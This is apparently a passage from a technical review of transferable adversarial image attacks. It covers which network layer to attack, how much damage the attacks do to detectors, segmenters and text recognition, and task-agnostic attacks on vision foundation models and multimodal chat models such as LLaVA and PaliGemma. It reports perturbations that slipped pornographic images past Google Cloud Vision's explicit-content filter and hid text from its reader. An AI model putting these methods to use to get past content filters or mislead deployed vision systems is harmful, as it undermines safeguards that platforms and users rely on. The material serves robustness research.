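A value of 2 means that the new image moves the layer twice as far as the guide did. The rule works as follows.

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer of the surrogate.
2. For each run, measure the disturbance at every layer, not only at the attacked one, and plot it against depth. The curve usually peaks at the attacked layer.
3. Choose the latest layer for which the curve still has a peak.

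In ResNet18 this is the third residual group, which gave the best results in the table above. Huang and colleagues checked the rule on ResNet18, SENet18, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, using each as the surrogate for the other three. With four kinds of guide, this gave 48 combinations, and by a count of their published results, the rule picked the best layer in 37.

Eight of the 11 misses have GoogLeNet as the surrogate. The rule selects layer 9 there, but the pooling step at layer 3 was better with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM guides, by at most 1.3 points of accuracy. GoogLeNet has two good depths with worse layers in between, and the rule always selects the deeper one because it uses the latest peak. The largest miss came with a guide from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower label-based method. DenseNet121 kept 58.3 per cent accuracy at the predicted layer and 51.0 per cent at the best one. Every figure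 for that guide is a multiple of one ninety-sixth, so the test probably used only 96 images, and the miss would be a difference of seven images.

A better reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues tested the pattern on the same four networks where they noticed it, all trained on CIFAR-10. Another is that the reader of the graph has to decide what counts as a peak. For DenseNet121, Huang and colleagues chose layer 7 in the preprint and layer 6 in the published paper. They used a different ILA loss in each version, so the position of the last peak may depend on the loss as well as the network.

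The two versions also explain the rule differently. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues supposed that networks have similar features up to some depth, and that the best layer is the last one before they diverge. They added that later layers tend to dampen a disturbance, so an attack should start as late as it can. The published version instead argues that deeper in the network, an I-FGSM guide points closer to the direction that fools several networks at once, and the path from features to class scores becomes closer to linear, which suits ILA's linear loss. It adds that in the last layers the surrogate's decision boundary is straighter than the one many networks would share, and the attack starts to overfit the surrogate.

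To test this last step, Huang and colleagues added three layers near the end of ResNet18, once with nonlinear units after them and once without. ILA's performance declined less steeply with the nonlinear units. That supports the revised explanation, but ILA follows a label-based guide and DR has no guide, so ILA's rule may not suit DR.

In the preprint, Huang and colleagues also ran ILA separately on each of 256 channels in one ResNet18 layer and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Channels whose activations varied more across the dataset gave more transferable attacks. They infer that such channels contain more information that networks share. These channels may equally have more influence on later layers.

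### Testing on another classifier

An attacker who distrusts such rules can test each layer on a second network of their own. This is worth doing only if the best layer stays the same when the target changes, and *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) gives evidence that it does. Its targeted Activation Attack changes an image of, say, a dog to bring its features at a chosen layer as close as possible to those of a plane image. The perturbation budget was 0.07 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 18 on the 0-to-255 scale.

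Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared attacks at 23 depths in DenseNet-121 and 15 in VGG-19. The adversarial images made with each of these surrogate networks were then tested on two other classifiers. For each surrogate, success varied with depth in the same way on both targets, but the pattern differed between surrogates. DenseNet-121 worked best at layer 21, just before the classification layer, and VGG-19 at layer 6, in the middle. Against ResNet-50, the attack from DenseNet-121 caused errors on 91.49 per cent of images and produced the intended wrong label on 75.13 per cent, compared with 84.12 and 42.53 per cent for a targeted version of MI-FGSM.

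Inkawhich and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the best layers. They first proposed that the attack needs a layer where images of different classes have clearly different features. The best layers separated the classes well, but the layer with the widest separation was not always the best. They also found that attacking a good layer tends to produce images that differ less from the originals overall, but more along the two directions in which clean images vary most. They concede that neither measure is conclusive. On ImageNet, the second measure pointed to layers 10 to 15 of DenseNet-121, while layer 7 was arguably the best to attack.

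The generators discussed earlier use layers chosen by similar searches. Nakka and Salzmann report that the best layer in each surrogate didn't depend on the target, so they didn't have to repeat the search. In VGG-16 they chose conv4-1. Zhang and colleagues, whose generator lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered features, chose the pooling layer right after conv3-3. All three choices for VGG-16 lie within one convolution of each other, even though one attack flattens the features and the other two push them away from their clean values.

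### One layer or several

An attacker can avoid choosing a layer by attacking several at once. Ganeshan and colleagues do this in FDA by summing the loss over every nonlinearity in the network. But the sum includes early layers whose features barely change and late layers whose features are specific to the surrogate, and the attack has to disrupt them all within one pixel budget.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) better isolates the effect of the number of layers attacked. It compares versions of the Feature Distribution Attack, a targeted attack unrelated to FDA, that attack one, two and four layers. It measures disruption at a layer as the rise in the probability of the attacker's chosen class, estimated from that layer's features. Attacking more layers raised disruption both earlier and later in the network. But disruption still dropped sharply in the last few layers unless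 the attack also included a cross-entropy loss on the output. Damage to the middle layers therefore doesn't necessarily reach the output, at least when the attacker wants a particular label. A task-agnostic attack can't use this remedy, because cross-entropy needs a label.

The ImageNet results of Huang and colleagues also give slight support to attacking several layers. TAP, which attacks all layers at once, did more damage to Inception-v4 than ILA did when it attacked one layer with a diverse-inputs guide. ILA did the most damage when guided by TAP's images, so the two approaches can work together. But TAP's loss also includes a label, so its advantage over ILA may not come from the number of layers alone.

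Nakka and Salzmann suggest that attacking a combination of layers might work better than attacking the single layer they used, but warn that the combination would need tuning. Five candidate layers give 31 possible combinations, and each would need its own generator.

### Where the middle is

Most of these papers recommend a "middle" layer, but the word can refer to at least three things. Relative depth is the share of a network's layers that the image has passed through. Resolution is the height and width of the feature map. The receptive field is the width of the image region that can affect a single activation. In VGG-16 all three change gradually, so "middle" is fairly clear. In other networks, a layer can be in the middle by one of these measures but not by another.

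The table compares layers that these attacks used in ImageNet classifiers. The measurements are independent calculations based on the standard architectures, with images 299 pixels wide for Inception-v3 and 224 pixels wide for the rest. Depth is the number of layers with learned weights along the longest path. "Distance generator" is the attack by Nakka and Salzmann, and "cosine generator" is the one by Zhang and colleagues.

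| Network | Attack | Layer | Depth (per cent) | Grid | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DR | conv3-3 | 44 | 56 × 56 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | Cosine generator | pooling after conv3-3 | 44 | 28 × 28 | 44 |
| VGG-16 | Distance generator | conv4-1 | 50 | 28 × 28 | 60 |
| Inception-v3 | ILA | last convolution before the modules | 10 | 71 × 71 | 23 |
| Inception-v3 | DR | end of group A | 29 | 35 × 35 | 127 |
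| Inception-v3 | Distance generator | second module after group A | 46 | 17 × 17 | whole image |
| ResNet-152 | DR and cosine generator | end of second group | 22 | 28 × 28 | about 155 |
| ResNet-152 | Distance generator | end of third group | 93 | 14 × 14 | whole image |
| DenseNet-169 | Cosine generator | end of second block | 22 | 28 × 28 | whole image |
| DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | end of second block | 31 | 28 × 28 | whole image |

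Relative depth is a poor guide, since the chosen layers lie anywhere from 10 to 93 per cent of the way through. ResNet-152 shows why. Its third group contains 108 of its 152 layers, so the ends of the second and third groups, though neighbours on the list of candidates, are far apart in depth. The receptive field varies just as widely, from 23 pixels to the whole image. (It gives only the outer limit, as pixels near the centre of the region usually matter most.)

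Resolution is more consistent, with a feature map about an eighth as wide as the image in seven of the 11 choices. An attacker facing an unfamiliar convolutional network could reasonably start at that resolution. But the agreement is partly convention, because researchers usually try only the ends of blocks, and later papers may have copied the layers of earlier ones.

The best layer to attack can also depend on the training data, even within a single architecture. In DenseNet-121, the attack worked best at layer 21 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 7 on ImageNet. Layer 21 is the end of the fourth and last dense block, and layer 7 is the end of the second, according to the layer table in the *Supplemental Material* by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019). This puts the best layer at 99 per cent of the network's depth on CIFAR-10 and 31 per cent on ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues note that the ImageNet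 networks make far more errors, and infer that their classes are arranged less alike in feature space. On ImageNet, the attack caused errors on 80.58 per cent of images but produced the intended label on only 2.57 per cent. Late layers may therefore be worth attacking when the source and target networks both classify the same few classes accurately, which can't be assumed when the target's task is unknown.

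A standard vision transformer has no middle layer that can be identified by resolution or receptive field. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, and the grid stays that size through every block. Attention also lets each token draw on every other token from the first block onwards. That leaves only relative depth, which was the least reliable guide for convolutional networks. The attacker must also choose what to distort within a block, such as the output of the attention step or the running total on the shortcut. Transformers such as Swin merge tokens as they go, so their grids shrink from stage to stage. Swin's second stage ends with a 28 by 28 grid, like the popular choices in the table, but that similarity isn't evidence that it is a good layer to attack.

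### From classifiers to other tasks

The most useful finding for a task-agnostic attack would be that a layer chosen on classifiers is also best against a detector or a text reader, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the sweep by Lu and colleagues, attacking the middle of VGG-16 worked best against both detectors and both segmenters, so the best layer doesn't seem to differ much between those two tasks. That layer is also very close to the ones that the generators used against classifiers.

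Nakka and Salzmann attacked SSD detectors through the same layers they had used for classifiers, and the detectors' performance fell severely. A layer chosen on classifiers can therefore work well on a detector, but another layer might have worked better. The detectors and segmenters in both papers have backbones that began as image classifiers or closely resemble them, so the best layer is more likely to be the same as for classifiers.

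The best layer to attack could be different for text reading, because letters consist of strokes and edges, which a classifier handles in its earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues provide a hint of this with a generator trained on one layer of VGG-16, which reduced accuracy from 93.78 to 57.38 per cent on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.03 to 90.44 per cent on SVHN, a set of house numbers. An earlier layer might have done more damage to digits, or digits may simply be harder to disrupt with a faint perturbation. Running one attack at every depth of one surrogate, and scoring a classifier, a detector and a text reader on the same images, would show whether the best layer depends on the task.

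## Measured damage to detection, segmentation and text recognition

Lu and colleagues tested DR on five detectors and two segmenters, keeping the choice of middle layer fixed for each surrogate. They used 1,000 validation images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC 2012, and ran the attack for 100 steps of size 4 with a perturbation budget of 16. For the VOC images, they scored only the 20 classes that VOC labels.

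The table gives each target's score on COCO and then on VOC. Scores are in mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the two segmenters, DeepLabv3 and FCN. The "weakest attack" is PGD from Inception-v3 with 20 steps of size 1, which left every target with a higher score than any other attack did.

| Target | Weakest attack | DR from VGG-16 | DR from Inception-v3 | DR from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
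| YOLOv3 | 46.8 / 67.5 | 19.8 / 38.2 | 24.2 / 45.1 | 22.7 / 43.8 |
| RetinaNet | 23.9 / 51.8 | 5.3 / 8.7 | 8.5 / 18.9 | 6.8 / 12.4 |
| SSD | 25.2 / 47.4 | 3.9 / 8.2 | 9.0 / 19.5 | 4.7 / 7.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 / 45.7 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 8.3 / 14.3 | 2.3 / 2.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 27.5 / 48.7 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 9.8 / 17.0 | 3.0 / 4.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | 49.4 / 56.0 | 17.2 / 21.8 | 23.2 / 29.2 | 22.7 / 27.0 |
| FCN | 36.8 / 40.1 | 12.9 / 14.4 | 17.1 / 20.9 | 16.4 / 17.6 |

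VGG-16 was the best surrogate for most targets, although none of them has a VGG backbone. ResNet-152 is related to the backbones of five targets, but it was only slightly better than VGG-16 against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and it was worse against RetinaNet and both segmentation models.

Combining surrogates hardly helped. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues ran DR on all three surrogates at once and tested the images on six of the targets. The combined attack was the strongest on three of the six, but never beat the best single surrogate by more than 0.6 points. They advise against combining surrogates because the improvement is too small to justify the extra computation.

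### How large the losses were

Lu and colleagues don't report clean scores for COCO and VOC, so the exact losses are unknown. The scores under the weakest attack give a rough lower limit on the clean scores, since PGD is unlikely to have improved a detector. By this measure, DR from VGG-16 lowered Faster R-CNN's score on VOC by at least 43 points and DeepLabv3's by at least 34.

Clean scores from another paper can't replace the missing ones. Zeng and colleagues measured 59.4 mAP for YOLOv3 on VOC without an attack, which is lower than the 67.5 mAP Lu and colleagues measured under attack. The two groups evidently used different versions of the network or different test conditions.

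Lu and colleagues tested DR on a third set of images, 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Every clean score on this set is 100 by definition, so the losses are known exactly. DR reduced the average score to 7.4 for the detectors and 16.9 for the segmenters. Individual detector scores ranged from 1.2 for Faster R-CNN, with the attack built on VGG-16, to 21.1 for YOLOv3, with the attack built on Inception-v3.

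These tests don't include random noise of the same size. Such noise would also change some predicted boxes and pixel labels, so part of each loss may not come from flattened features. The comparison with label-based attacks avoids this problem, because all the attacks had the same perturbation budget.

### Comparing attacks at equal steps

Across COCO and VOC, the detectors averaged 12.8 mAP under DR and 16.7 under TI-DIM, the best label-based attack. The segmenters averaged 20.0 mIoU under DR and 25.9 under DIM. But Lu and colleagues averaged each label-based attack over two settings, the usual 20 small steps and DR's own 100 steps of size 4, while DR's averages include only the stronger setting.

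The next table lists the 100-step results separately. The recalculated columns are independent averages of the published scores (30 for detection and 12 for segmentation).

| Attack | Detection, as published | Detection, 100 steps | Segmentation, as published | Segmentation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.1 | 20.7 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 22.8 | 18.5 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| DIM | 18.6 | 16.6 | 25.9 | 23.3 |
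| TI-DIM | 16.7 | 14.7 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| DR | 12.8 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At equal steps, DR's lead falls from 3.9 to about 1.9 points in detection and from 5.9 to about 3.3 points in segmentation. On ImageNet, its lead falls from 3.8 to 2.1 points for detectors and from 4.8 to 2.3 points for segmenters. DR still has the best average in every case.

A few of the published baseline scores look like misprints. For example, Mask R-CNN's score on VOC is listed as 27.7 after 20 steps of DIM from Inception-v3, but 44.6 after 100 steps. If the second figure should be 24.6, DIM's average in the table falls to 15.9, which is still behind TI-DIM.

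Lu and colleagues claimed in the introduction to their preprint that their attack left mAP 52 per cent lower and mIoU 31 per cent lower than the best baseline did. Both differences are about 23 per cent when calculated from their averages for COCO and VOC. In the averages with equal numbers of steps, the differences are 13 per cent for mAP and 14 per cent for mIoU.

DR's lead over the other attacks is larger when all of them stop early. The supplement reports a version of DR that takes 20 steps of size 1 on the COCO images. It beat every 20-step baseline in all 18 pairings of the three surrogates with four detectors and two segmenters. Its average lead over TI-DIM on the four detectors was 3.7 points at 20 steps and 1.7 at 100. Much of DR's advantage is therefore speed, since the label-based attacks partly catch up when they run for longer.

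In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object to comparing attacks by step count, because an attacker wants the most success in a given time and can take more steps if each one is faster. By that standard, the comparison is slightly unfair to DR. A DR step on VGG-16 stops at conv3-3 and needs about 60 per cent of the arithmetic of a full pass, by an independent count, so DR could take about 165 steps in the time that a label-based attack needs for 100. The extra steps would probably help little, because going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the average score of those four detectors by only about one point.

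Suya and colleagues also found that some newer attacks lose their reported advantage once the older attack has the same information. Here the label-based attacks may have had a different disadvantage. COCO and VOC photographs have no ImageNet label, so the attacks must have used a substitute, probably the surrogate's own top prediction. Many of these photographs also contain several objects, and one label can cover only one of them. But DR also led on ImageNet photographs, which do have a correct label, so this disadvantage can't fully explain its lead.

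### Why YOLOv3 is an exception

DR was the strongest attack in 25 of the 30 detection comparisons on COCO and VOC, and all five exceptions were on YOLOv3. Lu and colleagues report one exception in the 12 segmentation comparisons, but their table shows two, both for DeepLabv3 on VOC. With images generated on VGG-16, MI-FGSM lowered mIoU to 21.6 and DR to 21.8. With images generated on ResNet-152, TI-DIM lowered it to 26.6 and DR to 27.0.

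With the ImageNet results included, DR won two of nine comparisons on YOLOv3, five of nine on DeepLabv3 and all 45 on the other five targets. On YOLOv3, it fell short by less than a point on COCO but by more on VOC, where TI-DIM led by 4.8 points with images generated from VGG-16, 2.9 with Inception-v3 and 7.1 with ResNet-152.

Backbone mismatch doesn't easily explain the YOLOv3 results, although none of the surrogates closely resembles its backbone, DarkNet-53. VGG-16 doesn't resemble ResNet-50 or MobileNet either, yet DR attacks crafted on VGG-16 badly degraded detectors that use those backbones. DarkNet-53 also has the same kind of shortcut connections as ResNet, so its design isn't obviously more unusual than theirs. The misses on DeepLabv3 also count against this explanation, because its ResNet-101 backbone is closely related to ResNet-152, one of the surrogates.

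YOLOv3 was a hard target for every attack. Even TI-DIM from VGG-16 left it with 33.4 mAP on VOC, while no other detector kept more than 16.7 under the same attack. A higher clean score could explain part of this gap, but not most of it. On VOC, YOLOv3's score under DR from VGG-16 was 57 per cent of its score under the weakest attack, compared with 17 per cent for RetinaNet. Something makes YOLOv3 resistant to attacks in general, and this resistance reduces DR's effect more than TI-DIM's.

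This might be because YOLOv3 is usually trained on images with varied sizes and colours, which could make it less sensitive to the faded colours that DR tends to produce. TI-DIM blurs its gradients, so its perturbations are smoother and may survive resizing better. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The choice of layer may also help explain TI-DIM's lead when the images were made with ResNet-152. Jia and colleagues ran DR on three layers of that network and tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Attacking the middle layer, which Lu and colleagues later used, reduced YOLOv3 to 41.6 mAP and RetinaNet to 29.5. Attacking the deepest layer reduced them to 38.5 and 20.5. A deeper layer might therefore have narrowed TI-DIM's lead, but in VGG-16, attacking the middle of the three layers lowered both detectors' scores the most.

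The exception also depends on the settings. At 20 steps on COCO, DR from VGG-16 reduced YOLOv3 to 21.2 and TI-DIM reduced it to 25.8. With 100 steps, TI-DIM improved by 6.3 points and DR by only 1.4, which put TI-DIM narrowly ahead. Lu and colleagues also ran all the attacks on COCO for 20 steps with a budget of 8:

| Surrogate | YOLOv3, best baseline | YOLOv3, DR | DeepLabv3, best baseline | DeepLabv3, DR |
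|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 34.7 (MI-FGSM) | 31.5 | 38.7 (MI-FGSM) | 34.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 40.1 (PGD) | 41.1 | 46.9 (MI-FGSM) | 42.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3 (DIM) | 33.6 | 42.5 (DIM) | 36.5 |

DR won five of the six comparisons, including two on YOLOv3. The one loss may be due to a misprint. PGD's YOLOv3 scores are 40.1 with Inception-v3 as the source model and 47.5 with ResNet-152, which makes PGD stronger from Inception-v3, but with a budget of 16 it was always weaker from Inception-v3. If the two scores were printed in the wrong order, DR won all six.

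DR's advantage on YOLOv3 therefore seems to disappear when the label-based attacks have enough steps and a large enough perturbation budget. Lu and colleagues tested only one YOLOv3 network, so the effects of its backbone, head and training can't be separated. Testing the same YOLO head on a ResNet and on DarkNet-53, with identical training, would isolate the backbone's effect.

### Google's cloud services

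The test closest to a real attack targeted Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models the attackers couldn't inspect. Jia and colleagues sent it 100 images from each of three collections: ImageNet for labelling and object detection, a set of pornographic images for the explicit-content filter, and COCO-Text for text recognition. Lu and colleagues later repeated their figures. The table gives the scores for adversarial images computed on VGG-16, measured against the service's own output on the clean images.

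| Task | DR | DIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (accuracy, %) | 23 | 39 | 41 |
| Objects (mAP) | 32.9 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Explicit content (accuracy, %) | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Text location (AP) | 20.9 | 29.9 | 38.2 |
| Words read correctly (%) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.9 |

Images made using an ordinary ImageNet classifier thus got about two thirds of the pornographic pictures past the filter and made nearly all the words unreadable to the service. DR also did the most damage when the images were made using ResNet-152, except in locating text, where DIM lowered the score to 34.2 and DR to 34.6.

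With only 100 images, a score of 23 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. DR's 16-point lead over DIM on labels is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

The attacks also used different optimisers and perhaps different numbers of steps. MI-FGSM and DIM took 20 steps, but neither paper states how many DR took. At its learning rate of 0.05, DR would need about 320 steps to reach the limit of 16 if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but only two if they ran from 0 to 1. This test omits TI-DIM, the best label-based attack on the public detectors.

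The text result needs random noise as a further control. Even the label-based attacks left the service able to read only about 16 per cent of the words, so small printed text may be fragile under any perturbation of this size. Image size could also matter, because VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels wide, and shrinking a photograph to that size can make its text illegible without any attack. A fair comparison would need clean reference images of the same size.

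Scoring each task separately also leaves out the example that motivated the work, in which a criminal hides a web address in a pornographic image and needs that one image to get past both the text reader and the filter. Jia and colleagues tested the two services on different images, so their results don't show how often a single image would get past both.

### Tests by other groups

One claim about DR is that an attack without labels can transfer from a classifier to other tasks. A stronger claim, which needs separate evidence, is that it transfers better than good label-based attacks. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of DR with their own Cross-Task Attack, discussed earlier, provides evidence on both because it also included random noise and newer label-based attacks.

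The results support the weaker claim. With a perturbation budget of 16, DR lowered the scores of two detectors and two segmenters by 12 to 16 points more than random noise did, and with a budget of 10 the difference was still 9 to 11 points.

The same test provides evidence against the stronger claim. The table compares scores on VOC with a perturbation budget of 16. "Frequency attack" refers to S²I-FGSM used alone, a label-based attack that alters the image's frequencies during the computation. For Lu and colleagues, the table uses the VGG-16 results.

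| Target | DR, Lu and colleagues | DR, Zeng and colleagues | DR with random blur | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.8 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 26.7 |
| DeepLabv3 | 21.8 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 50.2 |
| FCN | 14.4 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 38.5 |

The frequency attack beat DR on every target, by 4 to 12 points. Random blur, from *Boosting cross-task adversarial attack with random blur*, adds random erasing and Gaussian blur to the attack's steps. It improved DR by less than two points on each target, so DR still trailed the frequency attack.

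The first two columns of scores are harder to explain, because they agree almost exactly on YOLOv3, but DR did far less damage to the other three targets in the later test. Zeng and colleagues used the whole VOC validation set and targets trained on VOC, whereas Lu and colleagues used 1,000 images and targets trained on COCO. Image size may have differed too. YOLOv3 no longer stands out as resistant in the later test, where DR removed 36 per cent of its clean score and 40 per cent of Faster R-CNN's. This is a further reason to doubt that DarkNet-53 itself protects against DR.

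Zeng and colleagues may also have run a weak version of DR. In their ImageNet test, DR only cut the accuracy of the classifier VGG-19 from 72.9 to 46.2 per cent, even though they describe DR as using a VGG network as its surrogate. The frequency attack cut it to below 1 per cent. They don't name the surrogate for the label-based attacks, and a better surrogate can matter more than a better loss. One group was promoting DR and the other was comparing it with a method of its own, so neither test is neutral. A fair rerun would give every attack the same surrogate, image size and computing time.

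This 2024 comparison appears to be the latest published retest of DR on convolutional detectors and segmenters. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that transfer attacks on such tasks have received little attention compared with those on classification. It also describes OSFD, a 2024 attack on detectors that combines image transformations with a loss on intermediate features. Such combinations make it less clear whether feature losses or label-based attacks work better, because much of the recent progress in label-based attacks came from transformations that a feature loss can also use.

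Other recent work shows that an attacker gains a lot from knowing the task. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), an ordinary PGD attack computed on one convolutional segmenter, apparently FCN, lowered the scores of seven others on street scenes from 77–80 mIoU to 3–8. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless describe transfer between segmenters as poor, and attribute this to differences between the surrogate's features and the target's. The two accounts are compatible if the seven segmenters had backbones much like the surrogate's. Several of them share a ResNet-50, and the two with a ResNet-101 had the highest scores under attack.

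Systems with low average scores can also fail in different ways. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that compares a detector's output with a segmenter's, tested on 30 pairs of models. Perturbations made for one task transferred to the other when the architectures were similar, but their effects were inconsistent across models, for instance in how many objects each model found. Comparing the two outputs can therefore still expose an adversarial image that damages both systems.

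## Targets built on the same backbone

Many vision systems now share exactly the same backbone. A vision foundation model is a large network that its developer trains once on a broad collection of images and releases for others to reuse. Engineers often freeze its weights and train only a small task head, so a classifier, a segmenter and an image search engine may all compute identical features. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) call such a backbone a "single point of failure".

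An attacker can download the backbone and use it as the surrogate without knowing the target's head. In this gray-box setting, a successful attack can support only the claims about later layers and heads, not the claim that different networks have similar features.

### Pushing centred features apart

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), the attack distorts the backbone's output, which is still an intermediate feature map in the whole system. The main backbone is DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. It produces a token for each image patch and one class token that summarises the whole image. The attacker can target the patch tokens, the class token, or both.

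1. Run a set of training images through the backbone and average their features to get a mean, μ.
2. Compute the clean image's features, z₀, and subtract μ.
3. Compute the altered image's features, z, subtract μ, and measure the cosine similarity between the two results.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers this similarity, clip any change above 8, and return to the third step, for 50 steps in all.

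The loss to minimise is

$$L=\cos(z-\mu,\;z_0-\mu)$$

Subtracting the mean can help because some backbones' features all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Suppose the mean is (10, 0), the clean features are (11, 1) and the altered ones are (9, −1). These are on opposite sides of the mean, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. After centring, the features are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the similarity is −1. In practice, centring made little difference. Without it, the attack reduced the accuracy of four backbones to between 0.4 and 10.4 per cent, and centring lowered each figure by at most 3 percentage points.

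The published algorithm starts from the clean image, where the gradient of the cosine is zero with or without centring. The code presumably adds a little noise or relies on rounding errors to move away from that point.

Pulfer and colleagues compare attacks at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which limits the average change instead of the largest one. This ratio corresponds to a root mean square change of about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. Changing every pixel value by 16, the budget in most of the earlier tests, would give 24 decibels, so these perturbations are much fainter.

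### Two heads on DINOv2

The first test used images from PASCAL VOC and frozen DINOv2 backbones with a classification head and a segmentation head. The table gives accuracy for classification and mIoU for segmentation. ViT-S, the small version of DINOv2, has 21 million weights, and ViT-B has 85 million.

| Attack | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
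|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The patch-token attack ruined performance on both tasks without using either head. The heads can handle ordinary distortions, since ViT-S kept at least 94 per cent accuracy and 80 mIoU under JPEG compression, blurring and doubled contrast.

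The last layer was the best one to attack, unlike in most of the convolutional networks discussed earlier. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the patch tokens of ViT-S at different depths, classification accuracy was 18.7 per cent for layer 3, 72.6 for layer 5, 9.8 for layer 8 and 0.1 for layer 12. They don't explain why attacks on the middle layers were weaker. The last layer's result is easier to explain, because the heads use its output directly and no later layer can correct the distortion. The earlier objection to attacking late layers still applies when the target uses an unrelated backbone.

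### What an attacker gains by ignoring the task

To compare the feature attack with attacks made for one task, Pulfer and colleagues define its relative efficiency:

$$\eta=100\times\frac{P_{\text{agnostic}}-P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{specific}}-P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here P is the task score. On ViT-S, the patch-token attack lowers mIoU by 69.8 points and the segmentation attack lowers it by 72.2, so the relative efficiency is 97 per cent. On ViT-B it is 102 per cent. No attack could lower mIoU more than the strongest possible segmentation attack, so a value above 100 per cent means that the segmentation attack used here was not the strongest possible. The ViT-S figure is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives an mIoU of 11.8 under a segmentation attack instead of 9.2, which would raise the relative efficiency to 100 per cent.

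The formula also works for an attack made for the wrong task, and the advantage of ignoring the task depends on which task the attack was made for. The segmentation attack reaches a relative efficiency on classification of only 58 per cent on ViT-S and 55 per cent on ViT-B. The classification attack reaches 85 per cent on segmentation on ViT-S and 93 per cent on ViT-B, where it does more damage than the task-agnostic class-token attack. An attacker with a classification head who switched to the patch-token attack would therefore raise the relative efficiency on segmentation only to 97 per cent on ViT-S and 102 per cent on ViT-B.

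One reason may be that if a segmenter outlines a bus perfectly but labels it a train, mIoU counts the bus pixels as errors. In sample images, the classification attack often changed an object's class but left its outline nearly intact. The 85 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the attack destroyed the backbone's information about where objects are. The reverse attack failed to change the predicted class in three of the six samples.

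Head design could add to the imbalance. For their tests across backbones, Pulfer and colleagues built segmentation heads that combine the class token with every patch token. If the heads here did the same, a classification attack that corrupted the class token would affect the whole mask.

For models that output text, attacks that ignore the task seem to transfer better between tasks. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied chat models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures and process them with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Attacks on the whole model that were designed for captioning did little harm to question answering, and vice versa. An attack on the CLIP encoder alone harmed both, removing up to 94.5 per cent of the captioning score and 75.7 per cent of the question-answering score with budgets of only 2 and 4. It took about an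 eighth as long as a task-specific attack that runs through the language model.

### Search, captions and questions

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked image retrieval, in which a program finds other photographs of the same Oxford building. On the easy queries, mAP fell from 82.1 to 0.6 with ViT-S and from 85.2 to 7.4 with the largest DINOv2 model. These results are weaker evidence of transfer across tasks than they seem, because the program ranks photographs by the similarity of their features. Lowering that similarity is close to a task-specific attack, and Belousov and colleagues use it to attack retrieval.

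CLIP's zero-shot classification is similar, since it picks the class whose written name best matches the image's features. Its accuracy fell from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent under attack.

Captioning is a harder test, because a language model processes the features before producing a caption. The target was PaliGemma, which combines SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, with the language model Gemma. The attack used only SigLIP. CIDEr scores a caption by how closely it matches captions people wrote, and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

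| Distortion | Captions (CIDEr) | Yes/no questions (%) | Counting questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 95.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| 45 decibels | 33.0 | 83.4 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| 40 decibels | 16.4 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| 35 decibels | 3.6 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

In one example, the attack changed the caption for three dogs near a fire hydrant to one about a cat eating a dead mouse. Question answering was less affected than captioning, partly because a guess can be right. Random answers to yes/no questions would score about 50 per cent, so at 35 decibels the model had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

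A better search for the perturbation can also help an attacker who has the exact encoder. With a budget of 3, or roughly 40 decibels, Belousov and colleagues found that ordinary PGD on SigLIP's features lowered PaliGemma's score on other questions from 77.1 to 51.8 per cent, while SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered it to 32.7 per cent.

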